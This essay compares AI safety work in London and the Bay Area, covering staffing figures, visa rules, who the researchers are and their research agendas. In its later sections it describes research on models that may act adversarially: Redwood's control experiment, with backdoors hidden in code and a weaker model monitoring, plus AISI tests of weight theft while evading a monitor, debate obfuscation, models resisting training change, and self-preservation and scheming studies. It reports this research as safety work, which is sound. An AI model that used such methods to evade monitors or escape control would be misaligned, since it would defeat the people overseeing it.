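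Surveys of effective altruists, a group from which safety organizations recruit, go back further than job data and do show London overtaking the Bay Area. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found 6.3 percent of respondents in the Bay Area and 5.6 percent in London. In the 2024 survey, analyzed by Elsey and Moss, London had 6.7 percent and the Bay Area 5.7. Washington's share had been rising for years. But most effective altruists don't work on AI, and Elsey and Moss caution that a city's share can change because local organizers urge more people to respond.

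Figures for AI jobs in general can't show whether the concentration in Berkeley has been reversed, because safety workers are too small a share of the total. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were helping to build AI systems in March 2026, or about 470 for every safety worker McAleese counted worldwide.

### Share, growth and decisions

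The Bay Area's share of technical work has not fallen measurably. It was 48 or 50 percent in 2022, depending on the method, and 47 percent in 2025. Its share of governance work fell from 18 to 13 percent, but governance was not concentrated in Berkeley to begin with, since Britain had about twice as many governance staff as the Bay Area in 2022. The main change in governance was that the European Commission started hiring.

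London passes the test of faster growth in technical work, but it still has fewer technical staff than the Bay Area. By the first method, London's technical staff tripled from 40 to 122, while the Bay Area's rose by about half, from 184 to 283, so the Bay Area's lead widened from 144 people to 161. The older method shows higher percentage growth for the Bay Area than the table does, but it also shows London growing several-fold and the lead widening.

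More recent figures narrow the gap. AISI had at least 100 technical staff by June 2026, twice the number on McAleese's list, and Anthropic reportedly had its 60 safety researchers in London. Adding both would bring London's total to about 232. That is still fewer than the 283 people the Bay Area had in September 2025, and the comparison leaves out any Bay Area hiring since then. London could pass the Bay Area within a few years if Anthropic fills its new building with safety researchers, but its sales staff will also need space there.

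The number of people working in governance grew fastest in Brussels, from zero to 50 at the AI Office. Britain's lead over the Bay Area also widened, from 57 people to 81.

Most of the important decisions about technical work are still made in the Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic set their research plans and approve new models in San Francisco. DeepMind's safety team in London chooses most of its own projects, but Google's chief executive in California can release a model over the team's objections. Coefficient Giving, which funds safety research, is also in San Francisco. London's main gain is AISI's Alignment Project, which gives researchers another source of grants.

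Decisions about AI governance have always depended on governments, mostly outside California. The AI Office in Brussels now has legal powers over AI companies, and the US government showed its informal power when it interrupted AISI's testing in September 2026. London has more governance researchers on McAleese's list than Brussels or Washington, but no comparable power. The Bay Area influences governance mostly through funding. Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the research in London and Washington.

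## Who does safety work in each place

McAleese's lists show roughly how many people work on safety in each city, but not who they are. A new office in London might hire people who would never have gone to Berkeley, such as a Spanish engineer or a British civil servant, or it might just as easily hire people who would otherwise have moved there.

Nobody seems to have surveyed safety staff city by city. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey that collected demographic data from about 125 alignment researchers, but it covered the community as a whole. The best local figures come from training programs, whose participants are usually newer to the field than the people who employ them.

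### Degrees, earlier jobs and sex

ARENA, the London boot camp, published details of the 26 people who completed its May and June 2026 round. MATS, whose programs ran mainly in Berkeley, also recorded the highest degree of the 72 alumni in its 2024 survey.

| Highest degree | ARENA, London (26 people) | MATS alumni (72 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate | 46% | 20% |
| Master's | 31% | 40% |
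| Bachelor's | 23% | 40% |

London looks far more academic because ARENA counted degrees in progress, while MATS counted only completed ones. Eight of the 26 ARENA participants were doctoral students when they arrived, so at most four, or 15 percent, had finished a doctorate, slightly below the MATS figure. The data are therefore not good evidence that London attracts better-qualified people.

Participants' earlier careers are a better measure of whether ARENA is finding new people. Besides the eight doctoral students, eight participants were already doing AI safety work or fellowships, and six had accepted full-time safety jobs before the course began. Only one was working as a software engineer, although earlier rounds had leaned toward mid-career engineers. Some of the academics were new to AI safety and came from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

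Seven of the 26 were women, compared with ten of 29 in the previous round, or 31 percent across both. The groups are too small to show a trend or a difference from Berkeley. ARENA called the summer group geographically diverse and listed Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, but didn't give the number from each. It said ages were similar to those in the previous round, also without giving figures.

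What people publish reflects ties to the rationalist community. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication among the MATS alumni, at 45 percent. One alum called MATS the most significant event of their life "besides reading the sequences", a set of essays by Yudkowsky. Another said the program had made them feel they had no place in the field. ARENA recruits from a similar circle. It advertises through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety channels and its own mailing list, and prefers applicants who seem likely to work on safety. This is a sensible way to fill a small course, but it won't reach many people who have never heard of the field.

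AISI's leaders are a more mixed group. Of seven people who have held senior posts there or in the taskforce before it, four came from government and one was an investor. The two who led the technical side, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, came from AI companies. In London, then, people new to the field came in to run a safety organization, while people already known in the field led the science. The backgrounds of seven leaders don't show where the 100 technical staff came from.

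### Visas and government rules

Most foreign professionals who work for an American company need an H-1B visa, which normally costs the employer $2,000 to $5,000 in fees. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new visas. The order generally did not apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the country, so it favored people who had attended American universities.

In June 2026, a federal judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged the $100,000 H-1B fee, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. An appeals court refused in July to suspend the ruling (Raymond (2026), *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump still extended the order for another year, and the government's appeal was pending in September (Pavithran (2026), *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). Employers don't have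 to pay the fee for now, but an organization that wants to hire someone next year can't count on that.

The government is also seeking the same result through regulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for petitions that fall under the annual limit on H-1B visas. American law exempts universities and nonprofit research organizations from that limit. Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would pay the fee for a new foreign researcher, but a university or a Berkeley nonprofit that qualified as a research organization would not.

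Britain is making it easier for highly skilled people to get visas. More than 100 companies can now recommend people for the Global Talent visa (Alencar, 2026, *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time*). On the Skilled Worker route, an employer sponsors the worker and must pay a minimum salary. From spring 2027, the minimum for each occupation will fall from the median wage to the 25th percentile (Electronic Immigration Network, *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*). This should help small nonprofits and junior staff most, since the big labs usually pay well above the current minimum.

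The October budget also extended the High Potential Individual visa to graduates of the world's top 150 institutions, which will admit more people but still select them by university. Founders may lose their own route, the Innovator Founder visa, because the government's migration advisers have recommended abolishing it (Electronic Immigration Network, *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*).

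Researchers may find it harder to stay in Britain, even as it becomes easier to move there. Under plans published in November 2025, a researcher's spouse would have to qualify for permanent residence separately. The government softened parts of the plans a year later, but Salmon still expected them to affect Britain's appeal to foreign scientists (*How earned settlement will affect UK research*, 2026). The economist Jonathan Portes argues that they would damage integration and people's freedom to change jobs. He also notes that work visa grants, including those for family members, had fallen 62 percent from their 2023 peak by mid-2026 (*Written evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes*). That figure covers every occupation, so it doesn't show that Britain is turning safety researchers away.

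Government jobs have further restrictions. Only US citizens can get US security clearance, with rare exceptions, and federal agencies such as CAISI mostly hire citizens even for work that needs no clearance. British vetting usually requires several years of residence, which can rule out recent arrivals even if they meet AISI's nationality rules.

### One engineer, three jobs

Elena is a hypothetical 38-year-old Spanish machine learning engineer who lives in Madrid with her husband and two children. She is considering jobs at a frontier lab in London, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and AISI.

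AISI's top research pay is about £145,000, or roughly $190,000. But if the nationality rules for its director also cover technical posts, Elena can't take the job because she hasn't already settled in Britain, while an equally skilled Irish engineer could.

Private pay varies much more. OpenAI's median salary for technical staff is about five times the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A stipend of $40,000 would therefore imply a salary of about $200,000. At the other end, the MATS extension pays about $92,000 a year, though most fellows are earlier in their careers than Elena. Suppose the London lab offers her £250,000 and the Berkeley nonprofit offers $220,000. Like Elena, these offers are invented to make the trade-offs easier to see.

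| | AISI | London lab | Berkeley nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | Up to about £145,000 | £250,000 (assumed) | $220,000 (assumed) |
| Elena's right to work | Probably none, unless already settled | Skilled Worker or Global Talent visa | H-1B visa |
| Her husband's right to work | His own status would decide | Yes | Usually not for the first years |
| Main risk | Short contract | Stricter settlement rules | The $100,000 fee |

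The nonprofit could apply for her visa at any time of year if it is exempt from the annual limit. But Trump's order, unlike the proposed regulation, makes no general exception for research nonprofits. If the government won its appeal, hiring Elena from Madrid could cost an extra $100,000. Over a three-year first visa, that is about $33,000 a year, or 15 percent of her salary. Her husband would probably have to give up his income, so her $220,000 salary might have to support four people in one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

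Elena will probably choose the lab. It pays the most, her husband can work, and Madrid is a short flight away. London would then gain a safety researcher whom Berkeley employers would have struggled to hire, but she would work for a company rather than the government. If she would rather not work for a frontier lab, she could try Apollo, which sponsors visas.

People with families also drop out before anyone offers them a job. ARENA's report gives two figures for the number of summer offers it made, 30 and 35. If it made 35, eight of the people it chose couldn't come, for various personal reasons. One MATS alumnus had applied for years to safety jobs that fitted their constraints, and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

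### Why academics kept away

Many university researchers once had no opinion of AI safety because they hadn't heard of it. Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers for a postdoctoral project, and only 39 percent knew of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Some of the others thought it was important. Some felt unqualified to work on it or wanted to see more literature first.

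Academics who knew about AI safety often distrusted it. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them considered the field "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion."

LessWrong was part of the problem because its discussions, though fast and detailed, included confident claims that specialists thought unsupported. Safety researchers also had little interest in academic publishing. When Krueger asked some of them why they didn't submit to the usual conferences, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years won't want to spend months on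 peer review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

Universities also lacked the computing power and model access that companies have, which would have drawn researchers away even if every professor had admired the field.

The charge of insularity covers social ties and funding as well as publishing habits. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live together, date one another and work in the same few buildings, in London as well as the Bay Area. Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and MATS and ARENA depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had little to gain from publishing the criticism.

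Insularity can lower the quality of research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't follow the academic literature. Other critics compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language some 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. A small group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behavior in the same way. These critics take scheming seriously and want stricter experiments.

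Small teams have a practical reason to choose people they already know. Alex Altair, who recently selected people for his research team Dovetail, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he knew than to check a stranger. That is understandable for a small team with no personnel department, but if every small team does the same, a good physicist in Warsaw who knows nobody in the field will have to apply many times.

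O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate about AI, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Their sample was several times larger than the whole safety field on McAleese's count, so there are still many AI researchers the field could recruit, though they may not share its concerns.

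Academic attitudes to safety have changed a good deal. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students, and safety papers have become much more common at the main machine learning conferences. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, though that doesn't show whether the new applicants came from outside the established circles. Grants like those of AISI's Alignment Project will probably reach more senior academics than a shared office could, because recipients can stay at their own universities.

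### New people, or the same people in new places

London has done the most to broaden the field, mainly through AISI. The institute brought in civil servants and intelligence officials, and it spends public money that no EA donor controls. London's offices can also hire Europeans who would struggle to get a US visa. The city's nonprofits have changed less because they still rely largely on the field's usual donors and job boards.

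Safety work in Washington attracted people with political experience, such as the former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, and researchers who could read Chinese military contracts. Few of them would have used those skills in Berkeley. Their early funding came largely from the same donors, but many had earlier careers they could return to, which makes it easier to disagree with a funder.

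There is less sign in Boston that new kinds of people are entering the field. MIT and Harvard graduates were already joining it, and the student clubs mostly help more of them do so. A student who would have taken a job at a technology company may now choose safety instead, but the clubs have done little for engineers from less famous universities unless they already live nearby.

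## Whether London and Berkeley pursue different research agendas

Some people think the newer centers have changed what the field studies as well as who works in it. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says the British and Bay Area safety movements have "distinct identities and priorities" and argues that the resulting debate improves the work in both places, but gives no examples.

London and the Bay Area certainly have different employers, and a government institute will do different work from a frontier lab wherever it is. But the two cities would have different research agendas only if researchers with the same kind of job chose different problems in London than in Berkeley, and it is much less certain that they do.

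### What people say the differences are

People in London and Berkeley supposedly differ in how alarmed they are about AI. *JWS's Shortform*, by an effective altruist who writes as JWS, describes conversations at the 2024 EA Global conference in London. JWS found that people there had little trust in "Bay-Area EA" and shared few of its beliefs. Many thought AI safety was important but not the most important thing people had ever done, and hardly anyone JWS met held extremely "doomer" beliefs. JWS acknowledged that these people were probably not typical. The conversations are weak evidence about London's safety researchers because the conference covered every cause that effective altruists care about and, according to figures posted in reply, 55 percent of attendees came from outside Britain.

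Expectations about how fast AI will develop don't divide neatly by city either. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. McLean didn't compare cities, but two of his interviews run counter to the stereotype that Californians are more alarmed. David Krueger, then at Cambridge in England, thought the world could easily go from nearly normal to having superhuman AI out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy in California, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

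Attitudes to government are another supposed difference. Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, argues that Britain is better placed than the United States to oversee AI. In *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble*, a writer who signs as Mr. Counsel complains that the safety community in Berkeley rarely meets judges, regulators or conservatives and doesn't know how to talk to them. The main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's appearance on EconTalk, an economics podcast. Many of its listeners distrust central planners, so he could have warned them about an AI that ruled over voters and markets, but he gave his usual talk about badly aligned machines.

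That criticism fits Berkeley's social life better than Bay Area funders' spending. Open Philanthropy spent heavily on CSET and Horizon in Washington because it wanted to reach officials. Mr. Counsel also compares Berkeley with Boston and Washington, not London.

London and Berkeley are similar in their campaigning. In Berkeley, MIRI has turned from research to advocacy and wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. ControlAI campaigns for much the same thing in London. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts 15 people in advocacy at Bay Area groups and 10 at British ones, which is too few to show a difference.

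People also disagree about which city's research is more theoretical. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week stay at ARC, a Berkeley nonprofit that the visitor knew by reputation as unusually abstract. But *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* calls the research program that AISI funds from London "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

### The count by research type

Stephen McAleese's 2025 list of technical organizations gives each one a research type, which allows a rough comparison. These are the Bay Area and British groups, assigned to places as before:

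| Research type | Bay Area | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 95 (34%) | 0 |
| Evaluation | 31 (11%) | 69 (54%) |
| Miscellaneous | 92 (33%) | 52 (41%) |
| Safety of language models | 23 (8%) | 0 |
| Security | 15 (5%) | 0 |
| Control | 10 (4%) | 0 |
| Other | 17 (6%) | 7 (5%) |
| Total FTEs | 283 | 128 |

Britain seems to specialize in testing models and the Bay Area in studying their internals. But just three organizations employ everyone in the evaluation row: METR in Berkeley, and AISI and Apollo Research in London. If METR's founders had settled in London, the row would include no one from the Bay Area.

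Giving each organization a single type also distorts the picture. McAleese files all 50 of AISI's technical staff under evaluation, although some of them work on alignment and control. He files all 40 of Anthropic's under interpretability, although Anthropic also has a large alignment team. He files Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous, so Britain seems to have no interpretability researchers, although DeepMind has a well-known interpretability team there.

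The next table shows what happens when these assumptions change. The splits within organizations are guesses, meant only to show how much they matter.

| Assumption | Evaluation, Britain | Evaluation, Bay Area | Interpretability, Britain | Interpretability, Bay Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As listed | 54% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| MATS, Constellation and LISA left out | 58% | 13% | 0% | 39% |
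| AISI left out | 24% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Half of AISI's 50 do other work | 34% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| AISI has 100 people, half in evaluation | 39% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Anthropic left out | 54% | 13% | 0% | 23% |
| Ten of Anthropic's 40 do interpretability | 54% | 11% | 0% | 23% |
| Ten of DeepMind's 30 do interpretability | 54% | 11% | 8% | 34% |
| Half of AISI do other work, and ten people each at Anthropic and DeepMind do interpretability | 34% | 11% | 8% | 23% |

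AISI accounts for about 30 points of Britain's 43-percentage-point lead over the Bay Area in evaluation. Without AISI, Britain would still be ahead, but only because of Apollo's 19 people. Apollo has since made evaluations its second priority, so a new count might put it under another type.

The difference in interpretability holds up better. Reclassifying 30 of Anthropic's staff removes about 11 of the 34 points, but the Bay Area also has Goodfire and Transluce, with 44 people between them. The list includes no separate interpretability organization in Britain. This looks like a real difference in the kinds of organizations people have founded, though much of it could disappear if two successful founders moved to London.

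### A London project: making debate reward honesty

AISI's alignment team set out its plans in May 2025. It wants to find ways to train AI systems to be honest, since a deceptive system could hide its other flaws. The team organizes the work around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for very capable AI, so the team writes sketches and looks for gaps in them.

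Its first sketch concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question and a person who couldn't have answered it alone decides who won. If the truth is easier to defend than a lie, training the systems to win should also train them to be honest.

A lie can be easy to defend in a debate. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the mistake is. If it can challenge only one step and picks at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

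AISI and Google DeepMind have worked on a version called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent estimates the probability that each step is true instead of having to find the mistake. If all 1,000 steps must be true, and each has an independent 99.9 percent chance, the conclusion has only about a 37 percent chance. A dishonest debater defending the conclusion must point to a probability that is too low, but it has hidden the mistake so well that even it can't do this reliably. An honest debater also has to estimate the probabilities accurately to know which one to dispute, which may be hard in practice.

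Solving that problem would close only one of the gaps. A developer would also have to show that training had taught the systems to debate well, that good debating leads to correct answers, and that the systems behave the same way once people are using them. It would then have to show that being right most of the time is safe enough. An error rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 wrong answers in a million. That might be tolerable if the errors were random, but a capable model could time its errors to do the most damage.

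The alignment team hopes for "asymptotic guarantees", which are mathematical proofs that a method will work given enough training time, good enough human judgments and a large enough model. These are weaker than a proof that a particular model is safe, but they could apply to models more capable than any that researchers can test now. The proofs need to be combined with experiments, because during training a model might deliberately avoid behavior that would cause the training to change it.

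### A Berkeley project: using a model that may be hostile

Redwood Research's work on AI control doesn't require the model to be honest. In Redwood's first control experiment, published in December 2023, researchers treated GPT-4 as a possible saboteur. They had it write short programs and instructed it to hide backdoors, flaws that made a program fail only in rare circumstances. They then tried to catch the backdoors using GPT-3.5, a weaker model they assumed was trustworthy, and a small amount of human checking.

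In the simplest approach, the weaker model rates how suspicious each program looks, and people check the programs with the highest ratings. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and hides backdoors in ten, and people have time to check 20. If they choose programs at random, they have about an 18 percent chance of finding any backdoor. If each backdoored program has an independent 50 percent chance of being among the 20 highest-rated programs, they have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one may be enough, because the company can then stop using the model that wrote it.

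The approach works less well if the stronger model can write backdoors that look innocent to the weaker one. Researchers therefore have one team attack the safeguards as hard as it can while another improves them. But they can never rule out that a real saboteur would do better than the attacking team, particularly if it were much more capable than the researchers.

Neither project is confined to one city, though the contrast between them reverses the usual idea of practical British testers and Berkeley theorists. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI in San Francisco in 2018. Irving later worked on it in London, at DeepMind and then AISI, while Christiano founded ARC in Berkeley. AISI's alignment team now lists some of ARC's mathematical problems among those it wants solved.

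Control research has spread from Berkeley to London, where AISI studies it. Shah and Farquhar describe joint work by DeepMind and AISI on the practical difficulties of monitoring AI systems. Researchers can work on debate or control in either city.

### What the main organizations work on

AISI has the broadest agenda in London. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, loss of control, the effects of AI on society, and manipulation of people. AISI chooses them partly by asking where a government has a role. For the crime research, staff worked with other parts of government to write prompts asking for help with crimes such as embezzlement, gave them to various models, and measured how often the models helped substantially. A Berkeley nonprofit probably wouldn't make this a priority, because few nonprofits work with the police.

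AISI's work on loss of control is much closer to METR's. Its staff built 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must steal its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by another model. METR began as a team within ARC, which in 2023 tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. METR now measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can finish without help.

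The Alignment Project, AISI's grant program, is broader still. Its topics run from information theory to experiments on models, according to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. AISI said it deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated, which is some evidence of a distinctive British choice. A funder that thought only the next two years mattered would probably spend less on theory.

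However, much of the project's research takes place elsewhere. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The three grants it highlights went to LawZero in Montreal, to economists at Yale and MIT, and to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford in the Bay Area. Silverstein and Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million in funding, so a San Francisco company is also paying for research chosen in London. By August 2026 the project was closed to applications, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar program was unlikely that year.

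Google DeepMind's safety team, the largest at any company in London, used to avoid work on Gemini's immediate needs because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think progress on today's models should help with models that could speed up AI research, because the two are similar enough. They also want to be prepared if that speedup happens soon. The team is therefore an exception to any claim that London's safety researchers expect longer timelines than Berkeley's.

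DeepMind's interpretability researchers have made a similar change. They used to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, but shifted most of their effort to other approaches after the method mostly failed to help with practical tasks. In one investigation, they found that apparent self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions. Neel Nanda, who leads the group, teaches this practical approach to MATS fellows, most of whom work in Berkeley, so it is unlikely to stay a London specialty.

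Apollo Research, also in London, is more concerned about models that scheme. It wants to know whether future models will have harmful preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. Its *A Science of Scheming* lists a December 2026 article calling for a science of how training by reward changes models. Apollo's worry about the future is compatible with DeepMind's caution about particular incidents, but the two London groups emphasize different things.

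Anthropic is hard to place on one side because it studies nearly everything, including interpretability, control, debate, and models deliberately trained to behave badly. Redwood is narrower, and MIRI no longer does much technical research. A single "Berkeley" agenda would have to cover both Anthropic, which builds advanced AI, and MIRI, which wants to stop companies from building it.

### Two directors of one institute

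People in the same London office haven't always agreed on what AI safety is. Krueger and Yarin Gal of Oxford were the two founding research directors of what became AISI. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls that Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

Krueger belonged to the community that worries about AI destroying humanity. He thinks members of that community began using the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Other researchers could then join without sharing the fear that AI would destroy humanity. Some people later began saying "existential safety" because "AI safety" had become too broad.

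This is Krueger's account, and Gal might describe the difference another way. But the two men had the same employer, city and rank, and both came from old British universities. If they meant different things by the name of their field, it would be surprising if its meaning depended only on whether a researcher worked in London or Berkeley.

### Employer or city

The rival explanation is that employers determine what people study. Governments test models because they need to know about dangers, while companies work on training and monitoring because they have models to train and monitor. Sorting the organizations by type shows how well this fits:

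| Type of organization | London | Bay Area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government institute | AISI | None comparable |
| Company that trains leading models | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Independent tester | Apollo Research | METR |
| Campaign group | ControlAI | MIRI |
| Separate interpretability organization | None on McAleese's list | Goodfire, Transluce |

Where both cities have the same type of organization, the work is broadly similar. Most of the contrast in McAleese's list comes from the two rows where one city has no organization of that type. This strongly favors the employer explanation, though a few examples can't rule out smaller differences between the cities.

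Irving's career supports it too. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he says that when he left DeepMind he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted best inside an AI company. After two years at AISI, also in London, he called this "a bad take." He had come to think that company safety teams use a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because they concentrate on what companies do best and partly because of groupthink. He then decided to move back to the Bay Area, for family reasons, and start a nonprofit that would try several different approaches to alignment. If he's right, the new organization will differ more from nearby Anthropic than from some of AISI's teams.

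The people and money that connect the two cities should also keep their agendas similar. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that AISI hired leading researchers from DeepMind and other labs, which helped it gain companies' trust. Coefficient Giving funds groups in both places. Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would spend four months working inside OpenAI on a new kind of evaluation that Apollo calls "embedded." Researchers from AISI, Apollo and DeepMind, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Redwood, wrote a 2025 paper together arguing that developers should preserve models' readable reasoning, which suggests that their agendas are not opposed.

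Still, London can influence research through the employers it attracts, even without a separate school of thought. AISI is there because the British government is, and being near ministers gives its researchers different opportunities. In his first few days, Irving helped word the safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. METR might have given equally good advice, but it is less likely to be included in such discussions.

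### How to test it fairly

The cleanest comparison would use one team with people in both cities, such as Google DeepMind's safety team or, as its San Francisco office grows, Apollo's. Readers could sort several years of the team's papers by problem and method, with the authors' names removed. If papers from the two cities differed no more than papers from two groups in the same city, location would probably have little effect.

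Comparing a company's offices would be less reliable, because managers decide which work goes where. In 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed interpretability, cyber testing and societal impacts jobs in San Francisco, and alignment jobs in London. In an undated advertisement, Anthropic said that its alignment team's hub was in San Francisco and that the team was hiring in London mainly for control and for testing how alignment can fail. London's narrower range of topics therefore reflects the company's plans and doesn't show that people in London prefer those topics.

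MATS offers something closer to an experiment. Some of its fellows work in London only because they lack an American visa, which has little to do with their research interests. Researchers could compare these fellows' projects at the end of the fellowship, and their jobs a year later, with those of fellows who had the same mentor but worked in Berkeley. Comparing all fellows in each city would be misleading because, as MATS's *Autumn 2026* explains, some choose London to be near a particular mentor, and because ARC's fellows would make Berkeley look more theoretical.

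One round of MATS would be too small to show whether the two cities differ. Suppose 12 of 120 fellows were in London, and 30 percent of them worked on evaluation, compared with 15 percent in Berkeley. That gap could easily arise by chance, since it is only about 1.1 times the standard error, the usual measure of random variation. Over five rounds with the same result, the gap would be about 2.5 times the standard error, which would be fairly convincing.

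Published papers would provide a larger sample. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared AI safety with AI ethics, using software to group papers whose titles and abstracts were similar in meaning. Its 1,780 safety papers include work from AISI, DeepMind, Anthropic, METR, Redwood and MIRI. Anyone could add each author's city and type of employer to the public dataset, then compare London companies and nonprofits with their Bay Area counterparts.

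The dataset ends in July 2025 and leaves out blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Papers with authors in both cities would have to count for both. Even a complete dataset couldn't show whether the research at AISI's headquarters is shaped by the city or the employer, because the Bay Area has no similar government institute. The closest comparison would be the San Francisco office that the British government announced in 2024, if it grew large enough to choose its own projects.
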